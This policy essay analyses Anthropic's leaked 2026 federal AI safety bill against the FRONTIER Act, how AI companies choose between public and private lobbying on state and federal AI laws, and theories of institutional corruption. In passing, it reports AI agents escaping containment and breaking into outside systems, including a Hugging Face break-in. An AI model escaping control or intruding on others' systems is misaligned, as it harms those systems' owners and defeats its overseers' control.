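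The draft would also override state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, including much of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. States would keep their laws on child safety and civil rights but could not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk.

In June Anthropic had said that Congress should override state law only by enacting a "rigorous federal regime that meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework". It added, "Absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate."

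The draft falls short of that condition in several places. One option in the framework let an agency act when an evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe, even if the risk was not imminent. The framework also warned of "evaluator shopping", in which companies pick the least demanding evaluator. It suggested that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, or that an industry fund pay them. Under the draft, developers choose and pay their own evaluators.

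The framework had already raised the idea of a court order, listing court enforcement as one possible safeguard against an overbearing agency. It added that when a catastrophe was imminent, a restriction might take effect immediately and lapse unless a court upheld it, or the lawsuit might be fast-tracked. The ban on state suspensions also had some precedent. After the June shutdown of Anthropic's models, Cesar Fernandez, who runs the company's state and local lobbying, had said that only the federal government should be able to block a model, though he called the matter an evolving conversation.

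### The FRONTIER Act

Most critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in Congress in July 2026. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the same thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion, and lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law as the main targets of the bill's preemption clause. The two bills differ mainly in who decides that a model is too dangerous.

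| | Anthropic's June framework | Anthropic's draft bill | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | An agency or a court, among the options | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | The commerce secretary |
| Evaluators | Licensing to be explored | Register and certify themselves | Need a license from the Commerce Department |
| Who pays evaluators | Pooled or public funding suggested | The developer | The developer hires them |
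| New safety rules without a new law | Possible | No | Yes, within limits |
| State laws on disclosure, evaluation and incidents | Kept, unless federal law is at least as strong as the framework | Overridden | Overridden |
| State power to suspend a model | Not singled out | Removed | Not singled out |

If an evaluator concludes on Monday that a model already on sale could help an amateur make a biological weapon, the Commerce Department should hear about it by Thursday under either bill. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary can then order the model offline immediately, for up to 45 days. During that time, the company can demand a hearing but normally cannot go to court. The secretary can then issue a renewable 90-day final order, which a judge can overturn only if it is unlawful or arbitrary.

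Under Anthropic's draft, the model stays on sale until the department has written its case and persuaded a judge. Judges can act within hours in an emergency, but Anthropic waited 17 days for an order in its urgent lawsuit against the Pentagon.

The choice between the two procedures depends on which mistake is worse. If the evaluator is wrong, the FRONTIER Act could cost the developer weeks of sales, as the export restriction cost Anthropic in June. If the evaluator is right, the draft gives people more time to misuse the model. When the risk is mass death, that extra time is much worse than lost sales. Lost sales still matter if officials can invent a risk to punish a company they dislike, and Anthropic has good reason to worry about that.

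The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) makes the emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue to block any other attempt. If the Commerce Department had based its June letter to Anthropic on that kind of risk, the letter would have been unenforceable.

Anthropic's draft also bars other agencies from suspending models, according to Politico, but the company says it leaves export controls and other national security powers alone. If so, the department could send the June letter again. The draft would therefore protect Anthropic from a hostile administration less than it first appears to. The FRONTIER Act may protect the company better, while giving the government more power in an emergency.

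The FRONTIER Act has weaknesses too. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed evaluator. Evaluators would be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. The bill would let officials raise the thresholds that determine which companies it covers, but it does not say they can lower them. It also gives a new under secretary of commerce the job of writing rules and licensing evaluators, but it creates the position only in a line of its definitions. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the bill for doing so little to set up the under secretary's office.

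### The critics and Charlie Bullock

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the draft made him "viscerally angry", in comments collected by the newsletter thezvi. He argued that the draft would protect people from catastrophe less than existing law does. State courts can now order a company to stop doing something dangerous, but the draft would take away that power over AI models and give the federal government a version that would be very hard to use. He also objected that judges would have to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it on the market.

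Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, argued that by Anthropic's own June standard the draft should not have overridden state law at all, because it was weaker than the June framework and, in places, weaker than existing state laws. He also thought a proposal from June was out of date after a summer in which AI agents had broken into outside systems.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy group, said the draft would let companies write and relax their own safety criteria, though it praised the access the draft gives evaluators. Hashim complained that only another act of Congress could tighten the rules, because the draft would override state laws and leave the Commerce Department unable to set new standards.

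Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, was kinder, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and saying that Anthropic deserved some credit for proposing more than other frontier labs had. Bullock thought weaker emergency powers might make sense even to someone who takes safety seriously but does not trust the executive branch to use such powers responsibly. Bullock also preferred parts of the draft to the FRONTIER Act, such as its provisions on evaluators' access to information. Hashim also credited the draft with good security requirements and with ways of handling models that escape containment.

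But Bullock judged the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act overall, and called the missing licenses "kind of wild". Without them, evaluators would compete to offer the labs the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Anthropic had made much the same argument when it endorsed SB 53, warning that without legal requirements labs might cut back their safety programs to compete.

### Anthropic's reply

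Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, answered in an October 18 statement that thezvi reproduced. He said federal policymakers had wanted to see the framework written as a bill, so the company had sent text to a few offices already working on the subject. The draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted.

Cimino promised to revise the preemption language to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate whether a lab can shut down its models. Cimino said some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any AI law that did not limit regulation. Cimino compared the draft's approach to court orders with workplace safety and chemicals laws, under which officials also ask judges to act in an emergency. The harm thresholds came from California law, and Anthropic was willing to reconsider them.

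Cimino also pointed to changes made after the summer's incidents. Under the draft, a judge could halt a lab's internal use of a model, and companies would have to report any model that escaped and broke into outside systems. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, called the power over internal use a big improvement but argued that the Hugging Face break-in would not have triggered anything in the draft. If Cimino's description is right, the company would have had to report that break-in, though the government could not have blocked the model without evidence of a much larger danger.

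Mowshowitz also rejected the comparison with workplace safety. A factory accident does ordinary damage, he argued, but losing control of an advanced AI system might be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue about it afterward.

### Contradiction, compromise or ordinary drafting

Anthropic contradicted itself on preemption. Its framework set a standard that anyone could check, and its federal draft would have overridden state laws without meeting it. Cimino admitted that the draft left out things Anthropic wanted, which makes the contradiction harder to defend because the June condition required a federal law at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Anthropic also publicly supported state legislation in the same period. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, Fernandez wrote that a Massachusetts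 bill "raises the bar on AI safety". If that bill covers disclosure or outside evaluation, the federal draft would have overridden part of it.

The court order fits the framework better. Anthropic had written that courts might have the final say, and it then chose a particularly demanding version of that option.

The need for compromise could explain the preemption clause, because many Republicans want one. It explains the court order less well, since Obernolte, a Republican, had already sponsored a bill that lets the commerce secretary act alone. There is also some evidence that the limit on the department came from Anthropic. Newsquawk (2026), summarizing a Punchbowl report, said Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. The company had objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing injunction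 power, though it had also pushed for companies to disclose their risks publicly.

This account is secondhand and rests on unnamed sources. If it is accurate, Anthropic asked for a weaker enforcement power than two Republican senators were ready to accept. The talks mattered because, by September, the senators' bill was the only one with a chance before 2027, according to sources cited in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026).

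Ordinary drafting problems explain some of the rest. Bullock saw a few clear mistakes in the text and thought this was normal for a leaked draft. Cimino said the preemption wording was "not precise enough", which could explain why it seemed to stop states from setting standards for evaluators. But imprecise wording does not explain the ban on state suspensions well, because the ban had a specific purpose and matched what Fernandez had said.

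The request from congressional offices is also a limited defense, for Anthropic in 2026 as for OpenAI in 2023. The request explains why the company wrote the text, but the offices did not choose the terms.

### Whether secrecy was the fault

Companies routinely send drafts to legislators in private, and most of the objections to Anthropic's draft bill would have applied even if the company had published it. Privacy lets a company and a legislator try out wording without defending every line in the press. But the draft contained no security secrets, unlike the company's private reports of software flaws, and the framework behind it was already public, so Anthropic would probably have lost little by publishing it.

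Earlier publication would have helped, because outside readers found problems quickly. Mowshowitz says the draft was circulating in September, so congressional offices had probably had it for weeks before Politico published it. Anthropic promised changes two days after Politico's publication. Congressional staff may have raised the same objections privately, but there is no public sign of it.

Obernolte and Trahan had worked in the open. On June 4 they released a 269-page discussion draft that would have stopped states for three years from regulating how companies build AI systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The July bill narrowed this to disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but it also dropped the three-year limit, which was worse for states. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan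 FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters credited researchers, experts and civil society advocates with improving the bill.

The leak also makes Anthropic look worse than competitors whose drafts remain private. OpenAI said publicly in June that it wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier AI risks, so a leaked OpenAI bill with a preemption clause would not have contradicted that position. OpenAI would be more consistent on this point, but that would not help people who want to keep the state laws. Consistency between public and private positions is worth demanding because it lets people argue with the real proposal, whether or not it is any good.

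### What has changed since

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic told lawmakers it would rewrite the preemption section. Cimino also promised policy proposals on requirements for evaluators and said the company was studying stricter incident reporting and ways to prevent evaluator shopping. Cimino promised only to keep discussing the burden of proof for blocking a model. No revised text was public by early November, and on November 5, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) still described "an early, private draft" with the original terms.

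## Which regulatory fights companies take public

Anthropic published its framework for AI safety law in June 2026 but circulated the resulting bill in private. Political scientists call private contact with officials "inside lobbying" and public campaigning to pressure them "outside lobbying." Companies often do both at once. In September 2025 Anthropic's executives spent a week in Washington pressing officials for chip export controls and national transparency rules. That week they also told a small group of reporters what they were asking for, according to Semafor's *Anthropic presses lawmakers on AI's economic impact* (2025).

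On some issues, a company says nothing publicly or lets a trade association speak for it. Outsiders mostly see the public part of its lobbying, so a company that publicizes only its more admirable positions will look better than its lobbying as a whole would justify.

### Five explanations

The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider argued in *The Semisovereign People* (1960) that the outcome of a fight depends on how many bystanders join in. The stronger side wants to keep the fight private because it is already winning, while the weaker side has a reason to involve more people because they may change the outcome. On this account, a company goes public when officials have turned it down in private, or when it expects them to.

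Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2010) examines fights over corporate takeover rules in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, and finds that managers usually got the rules they wanted. Few voters cared about takeovers, so politicians deferred to the managers' expertise and lobbyists. Expertise and lobbying help much less on issues that voters follow. On this account, a company should speak publicly only after someone else has drawn voters' attention to the issue.

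Schattschneider and Culpepper both expect a winning company to keep quiet, so telling their theories apart depends on who started the public argument. Schattschneider's theory explains the case better if the company did, and Culpepper's does if the company joined an argument already in the newspapers.

The other three explanations concern motive. A company that cares about its reputation will advertise positions that customers, staff and voters like, and make its unpopular requests quietly. A company thinking about its rivals will campaign for rules that burden them more than itself. A company whose leaders have strong convictions will speak most about what worries them most, even if it loses money or friends by doing so. Because a sincere company can hold popular views that happen to hurt its competitors, the most useful cases for telling these motives apart are those where they conflict.

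### Seven fights

| Fight | Who spoke publicly | Who worked quietly or through trade groups | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | OpenAI, Meta and Google against; Anthropic wanted changes, then leaned in favor; Elon Musk for | Trade groups, against | Legislature passed it; governor vetoed it |
| Federal moratorium on state AI laws, 2025 | Anthropic against; OpenAI wanted one national standard | Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, for | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
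| California's SB 53, 2025 | Anthropic for; OpenAI wanted other ways to comply | Trade groups, against | Became law |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | An Anthropic co-founder voiced doubts; Anthropic and OpenAI later welcomed the law | Trade groups, against | Became law with much smaller fines |
| Chip exports to China, 2025 | Anthropic for controls; Nvidia against | Nvidia, through direct contact with officials | Trump allowed sales of more powerful chips |
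| Illinois's SB 3444, 2026 | OpenAI for; Anthropic against | Unknown | Stalled in committee |
| Antitrust waiver for safety talks, 2026 | Anthropic for; OpenAI said it did not need one | Companies approached Congress and regulators | Regulators hostile; consumers sued |

The third column is certainly incomplete, because lobbying reports do not state positions. The table also omits fights that no company took public, because they are hard to find. That is a serious problem for testing Culpepper's theory, which is mostly about issues the public rarely hears about. Companies won the shorter testing period in the June 2026 executive order largely through private comments, and he would expect such episodes to be common.

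### Speaking up when losing

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down, and let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. The state Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May 2024. OpenAI made its opposition public only on August 21, about a week before the final votes, when its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener. Kwon argued that such rules belonged at the federal level and warned that engineers might leave California. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticize a single provision of the bill.

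By then investors, trade groups, Meta and Google had been attacking the bill for months, and newspapers were covering it closely. OpenAI was losing and had joined the fight late, so its letter fits Schattschneider's theory and Culpepper's equally well. The legislature passed the bill anyway, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost and ignored how risky their uses were. Newsom was probably the reader who mattered most to OpenAI, which suggests that a company can go public to lobby one person.

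Anthropic asked for amendments in an open letter in July, got several of them, and then wrote in a second letter that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, without endorsing it. Concern for its reputation is a poor explanation, because the letters annoyed both sides. Musk supported the bill even though it would have covered his own company, xAI. His decade of warnings about AI suggests he did so out of conviction, but he was also in a bitter feud with OpenAI, which opposed the bill.

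The 2025 moratorium is a clearer example of a company appealing to the public. In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. It would have stopped states and cities from enforcing virtually any rule on AI, broadly defined, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*. Supporters had put the ban in a huge budget bill, so the House never voted on it separately. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging senators to keep it. Two weeks after the House vote, Amodei attacked the ban in a *New York Times* op-ed. Anthropic was on the losing side, and its strongest potential allies, such as governors and state attorneys general, were outside Washington.

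The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That margin overstates the opposition, because a compromise between Republican senators had collapsed the night before, and even Ted Cruz, who had championed the ban, then voted to drop it. Amodei's article probably mattered less than the objections of Republican governors.

The ban's supporters kept looking for ways to pass it quietly. They next tried to add it to the annual defense bill, another law that Congress feels it must pass, and the Institute for Law & AI noted that the wording was still secret at a late stage. That failed too, and the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, promised to "look for other places". The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI* reports that Wiener compared the idea to *Night of the Living Dead*. These attempts fit Culpepper's theory well, although legislators chose the venues, and their reasons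 may have differed from the companies'.

### Public praise, quiet amendments

SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it on September 8, 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. The company said it would have preferred federal rules but did not think AI would wait for Congress. Endorsing the bill was popular, suited a company that already published such plans, and matched what Amodei had long said about risk. Anthropic gave up so little by doing so that observers cannot tell from the endorsement which motive was at work.

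The companies that disliked the bill said little about it by name. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, sent Newsom an open letter in August asking California to treat a developer as compliant if it signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Trade groups argued against the bill directly. After Newsom signed it, OpenAI and Meta spoke approvingly of it, though neither had endorsed it.

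New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. As the legislature was passing it in June 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark worried online that its fines could hurt smaller companies, though Anthropic took no formal position. Alex Bores, the bill's co-author, answered that it covered only developers spending at least $100 million on training. Trade groups continued to oppose the bill through the autumn. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. The changes cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

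Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* lists New York among several states that softened their AI rules after a backlash from Silicon Valley. Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed the weakened New York law, the RAISE Act. Nobody outside the negotiations can say which companies asked Governor Hochul for which cuts. From the companies' public statements alone, a reader would conclude that the industry had supported the act.

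*Reproducibility is not construct validity* (Batzdorfer and Santagiustina, 2026) bears on whether businesses sound more worried in public than they are. It compares the survey answers and written submissions of 348 respondents to the European Commission's 2020–21 consultation on AI rules. A language model scored how much concern each text expressed on a scale from 0 to 5. Business associations' texts scored about one point higher than their survey answers, while public authorities' texts scored about the same as their answers or lower.

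The result is suggestive, but it is weak evidence of insincerity. Across all respondents, the scores for concern about safety barely correlated with the survey answers (0.03), so the model may have been measuring how often a text mentioned risk, and any submission about a risk law will mention risk. The survey answers also came from the same public website as the texts, so they were hardly private, and the consultation took place before frontier AI companies had much to do with Brussels. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina decline to interpret the gap as strategy. They usefully refine the quiet-politics idea by suggesting that even well-connected groups may speak up publicly when they are unsure that their private channels are working.

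### Unpopular in public

OpenAI's support for Illinois's SB 3444 is the hardest case for the reputation explanation. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would have protected developers of frontier models from liability for "critical harms" they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* gives the threshold for such harms as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage.

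Suppose a developer skips a test that any careful competitor would have run, and a customer then uses the model to make a weapon that kills 150 people. In an ordinary negligence case, the victims' families could argue that the developer had not taken reasonable care. Under SB 3444, that argument would fail if the developer had published its documents. The families would have to prove much worse conduct, such as knowing about the danger and ignoring it.

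Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked on bills that would increase developers' liability, told Fortune (2026) that the approach was "pretty indefensible". Opponents of the bill said that 90% of the people they polled in Illinois were against exempting AI companies from liability, according to Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026). The poll came from one side of the debate, and its question was broader than the bill, which covered only catastrophes and set conditions. Still, a company would not support this bill to improve its image.

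OpenAI said it supported the bill because the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people use the technology. PPC Land described this as a change of strategy, from resisting restrictive bills to backing a permissive one. But SB 3444 would have treated a developer as compliant if it accepted the EU's safety requirements or made an agreement with a federal agency, which is almost exactly what Lehane had asked of Newsom eight months earlier. The bill would also have lapsed if Congress passed overlapping rules. OpenAI wanted the same arrangement in both states, and in Illinois a legislator had put forward a bill it could support.

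Anthropic opposed SB 3444 although the bill's liability shield would have protected Anthropic too. That counts against a simple version of the rivalry explanation, since the bill favored no developer over another. Rivalry could still be a motive if Anthropic thinks it is more careful than its competitors, because it may then expect to lose fewer lawsuits than they do and so benefit less from a shield. Opposing the bill was also popular and consistent with the framework Anthropic published in June, so several explanations fit.

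The bill went back to the Senate's Assignments committee on May 22, 2026, according to BillTrack50 (2026). Publicity may have hurt it, as Culpepper would expect, but most bills stall with or without press coverage.

Within days the Illinois House passed another bill, SB 315, by 110 to 0. It requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and hire outside auditors. OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported it, while TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected to the audits. Any company that disliked the audits could let TechNet object instead of doing so itself. Anthropic also worked on the text, and amendments addressing its concerns and those of others clarified who could serve as an auditor and how auditors must protect proprietary information. Legislators also delayed the start from 2027 to 2028 and stated that the bill gave private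 citizens no right to sue. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports all of these changes but does not identify which company, if any, asked for the last two. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on July 6, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026).

### Chips and open models

Anthropic's commercial interests and its convictions both favor limits on selling advanced chips to China. The limits hold back Chinese labs that compete with Anthropic, and they cost Anthropic nothing directly. But two facts suggest that money was not the whole reason for its campaign. In September 2025 Anthropic gave up revenue by ending service to companies with majority Chinese ownership. It also kept campaigning after the chipmaker Nvidia agreed in November to invest up to $10 billion in the company. Two months later,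 at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

Schattschneider's theory explains the end of this campaign better than the beginning. Amodei was already arguing for strict controls in January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration was tightening them and his side was winning. During 2025 Nvidia's executives, who had frequent direct contact with officials, persuaded the Trump administration to loosen them. In December the president allowed sales to China of the H200, a much more powerful chip than it could legally buy before. By the time Amodei spoke at Davos, he had lost the argument in private and risked little by objecting publicly.

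The case of open models is less flattering, because makers of closed models would gain from tighter scrutiny of open ones, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes. Amodei argues that a developer cannot withdraw or repair a dangerous model once it has released the weights, the numbers that make the model work. That is true, but it also serves Anthropic's interests. An observer could learn more by asking whether Anthropic would accept equally strict limits on its own releases. It has proposed audits and fines for itself, but the draft bill it circulated privately made it hard for the government to stop a model.

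### The antitrust waiver

Before Amodei publicly asked for an antitrust exemption, AI companies already had a less public way to get one. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, had proposed letting developers share information about loss of control, cyberattacks, biological threats and Chinese attempts to steal data. Earlier in the year, senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

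In his September 12 essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei asked for a waiver that would also cover joint limits on the pace of development. Agreeing to slow down looks to an antitrust lawyer like agreeing to restrict output, unlike sharing a warning about a cyberattack. Law360 reports that companies also took the request for a broad exemption directly to Congress and regulators.

Three days after the essay, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said he would be "deeply suspicious" of such requests. The same day, Lehane said that OpenAI had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Lawmakers and smaller technology companies also objected, as PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports.

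None of the five explanations accounts for all of this. Schattschneider's fits if Amodei thought officials would never grant the larger request without public pressure. Culpepper's explains why the smaller request was included in a defense bill with little publicity while the larger one drew heavy criticism. Rivalry fits badly because a slowdown would bind Anthropic too, unless Ferguson is right that the real aim was to keep out newcomers. Conviction seems too strong a word for a single essay, but Amodei must have known that Trump's regulators would not welcome a request for permission to slow down.

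### How the companies describe their choices

The companies have said little about why they raise some issues in newspapers and others in private meetings. Amodei wrote in October 2025 that Anthropic says so when it agrees with a policy and proposes an alternative when it disagrees, but this doesn't explain where it chooses to announce its positions. His June 2026 essay comes closer, since it describes speaking openly about the risks as a duty. That duty can't be the whole explanation, however, because Anthropic did not publish its draft bill.

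Lehane gives a more practical account. In September 2026 he said that OpenAI supported both the FRONTIER Act and the Senate bill then taking shape, and summed up the approach as "Whatever we can get through". The two bills differed, and the Senate's had no public text yet. Supporting both is an easy way to appear in favor of regulation, but it also makes sense for a company that wants a single federal law and does not much mind which. According to Curi, Alex Bores wrote in reply to one of Lehane's posts that OpenAI's proposals were vague and that the company ultimately wanted to block states from regulating.

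Companies also risk little by making proposals that are unlikely to pass. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026) warned in April that the executives' sweeping plans might fail because Congress had already stalled on privacy and social media.

### What publicity costs

Public warnings about AI in September 2026 got Congress's attention. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, wrote that AI companies were building systems they would not be able to control. Within days, dozens of lawmakers were promoting new proposals, according to the Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, called the subject "scary stuff" on television and hoped to advance a bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

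Two weeks later, after Amodei, Altman and Musk had endorsed a slowdown, Cruz told Matt Laslo of Raw Story that he had seen "an awful lot of what appeared to be rent-seeking by giant companies". Senator Rick Scott said that when he was governor of Florida, businesses that asked him for regulation meant that they did not want competition. Senator Ted Budd wondered whether the companies were creating demand for their own future security products. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it': Republicans scoff at apocalyptic AI warnings* (2026) reports these remarks.

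Cruz could consistently think both that AI is dangerous and that the companies were exploiting the danger. But the contrast suggests that the speaker matters. Coxon had given up a job to speak out, whereas the executives stood to gain from some of the possible rules. Sam Silverman, a communications adviser, said in the same Hindustan Times report that most politicians had never heard from a researcher before. If that is right, a company that wants officials to believe its warnings would do better to let its current and former scientists speak freely than to publish another essay by its chief executive.

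The White House was harder to persuade. *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that Trump dismissed the push to limit AI as a "conspiracy" and that House Speaker Mike Johnson largely deferred to him. Two weeks later, the administration signed the voluntary accord that Mark Zuckerberg had promoted in private conversations. Meta had the most influence on the text, although Anthropic, OpenAI and Musk had been the most vocal. This would not have surprised Schattschneider, because widening a fight creates pressure to act but gives whoever started it no control over what action is taken.

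On October 5 Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, wrote to Anthropic's Dario Amodei to complain about his "panic-inducing commentary" shortly before the company's expected stock market listing. Moreno asked how Anthropic could invite Americans to invest their savings while warning that its product might lead to their extinction. He noted that investors were discussing valuing the company at almost $2 trillion, about 42 times revenue, and cited Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Moreno wanted Amodei to talk about national security instead, according to Stan (2026) in *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic's Dario Amodei*.

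The contradiction is smaller than Moreno suggests. Under securities law, a company selling shares is expected to tell buyers what could go wrong, and a chief executive who thought the risk was 25% and said nothing would be much easier to criticize. Moreno's letter is more revealing as a sign that some officials want companies to keep such estimates to themselves.

Other lawmakers disliked the executives' talk for different reasons. Curi found that even officials friendly to AI wished the founders would stop talking about catastrophe and build their products safely. Senator John Curtis, a Utah Republican, thought they were failing to explain the benefits. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, criticized Altman for saying, as Khanna put it, that the world should accept some bad things in exchange for those benefits. Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, wanted his party to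 campaign against the industry's political money. No public message could satisfy all four. The obvious way to avoid the complaints is to say the same things in private meetings, where Khanna's constituents and Anthropic's critics could not hear them.

Companies' public statements can also be used against them in court. Within a week of Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), alleging that they had illegally agreed to slow AI development. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the plaintiffs built the complaint from the companies' own public statements. It quotes Amodei's view that coordinating on pace would need a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. The right to petition covers the companies' requests to Congress but not an agreement among themselves to slow down, if one existed.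 Publicly endorsing a competitor's proposal does not prove an agreement, but company lawyers will notice that it gives plaintiffs much more to quote than silence would.

The companies have been less eager to answer questions in public. Meta agreed in advance to take part in the New York City Council's October 5 hearing on AI risk. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed only after the council threatened to subpoena them, according to its speaker, Julie Menin, and SpaceXAI stayed away even after a subpoena, as Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026) reports.

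Menin asked each company to quantify the risk of a catastrophe. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI replied that it did not matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of those was acceptable, and that companies should not train models they cannot show they can control. Menin called the answer "flippant at best", according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). Dwyer's standard was strict, and it would have been useful to ask whether OpenAI's current models met it. Companies don't have to answer that kind of question when they publish an op-ed or essay, so a company that sees a duty to warn the public should be willing to testify without a subpoena.

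## Tests and rules for deciding when access is objectionable

The definition of capture is little help in judging a company's access, because people can apply it only after a policy exists and only if they agree on what the public interest requires. Several political theorists have studied how officials reach decisions, and critics can use these theorists' ideas while a bill is still a draft.

### Institutional corruption

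The political theorist Dennis Thompson argued in the 1990s that an institution can become corrupt even when nobody takes a bribe. He called this institutional corruption and thought it could damage democracy as much as bribery does, if not more. His main example was the Keating Five, a group of US senators who pressed regulators on behalf of Charles Keating, a savings-and-loan entrepreneur who had given money to their campaigns. Raising campaign money and helping constituents are both part of a senator's job, so at least some of the five may have thought they were doing theirs.

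*Theories of Institutional Corruption* (Thompson 2018) reviews this idea and its rivals, along with Thompson's own early work, which he no longer fully accepts. He now considers corruption institutional to the extent that the official gains something politically useful, such as campaign money, and the outsider gets access more than a particular decision. The arrangement must also tend to subvert the institution's proper procedures, whatever anyone's motives.

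In *Institutional Corruption Defined* (2013), the law professor Lawrence Lessig calls an institution corrupt when people systematically use some legal influence that diverts it from its purpose or weakens its ability to achieve it. He compares this influence to a magnet that keeps a working compass from pointing north. He warns that calling an influence corrupting does not settle whether anyone should stop it. By his definition, the Washington Post "corrupted" the Nixon presidency, because its reporting made the administration less effective and less trusted, but he thinks the paper was right to do so.

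Critics of these theories ask who decides which procedures are proper. Thompson replies that theorists who disagree about much else still agree that citizens should have a fair chance to take part in decisions and hold their representatives to account. People who want opposite AI laws can accept this principle, so they may still agree that a process was unfair.

### Five tests

Under the exchange test, access is objectionable if an official grants it in return for something, such as a donation or the promise of a job. This is close to the *quid pro quo* that US courts require for bribery. Motives are hard to prove, but Thompson suggests that a donor who gives to politicians on both sides of an issue probably wants access more than a particular policy. Giving to both parties is weak evidence of this motive for the AI super PACs, because a group that cares about one issue can support politicians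 in both parties who agree with it. A bigger limitation of the test is that leading developers can probably get meetings without giving anything. Such access is not objectionable under this test, even if the official never meets anyone else.

The dependence test comes from Lessig, who argues that Congress should depend on the people alone but that its members have come to depend on the few who pay for their campaigns. The test is easy to apply because the pattern of donations is enough evidence, so no one has to investigate motives. It also applies to an agency that relies on the companies it oversees, such as a testing office that can examine a model only if the developer agrees. Thompson objects that the test misses a lot of lobbying. A lobbyist who has never given to a senator's campaign may still travel and socialize with the senator, and so have more chances to influence the senator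 than other citizens do. With AI, the test can also be too strict, because officials need some facts that only the developer knows. Some reliance is unavoidable, and it matters most when the agency has no other source and cannot risk offending the developer.

The exclusion test comes from the political theorist Mark Warren. *What Does Corruption Mean in a Democracy?* (Warren 2004) argues that the usual idea of corruption, an official breaking the rules for private gain, suits offices with fixed duties but fits politics badly, because in politics people are still arguing about the rules. Warren thinks everyone affected by a decision should have a chance to influence it in proportion to their stake. Exclusion becomes corruption when officials claim to accept this standard but break it, and the people they let in gain at the expense of those left out. A closed meeting about military secrets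 would not be corrupt by this test, but private talks during a supposedly open consultation might be.

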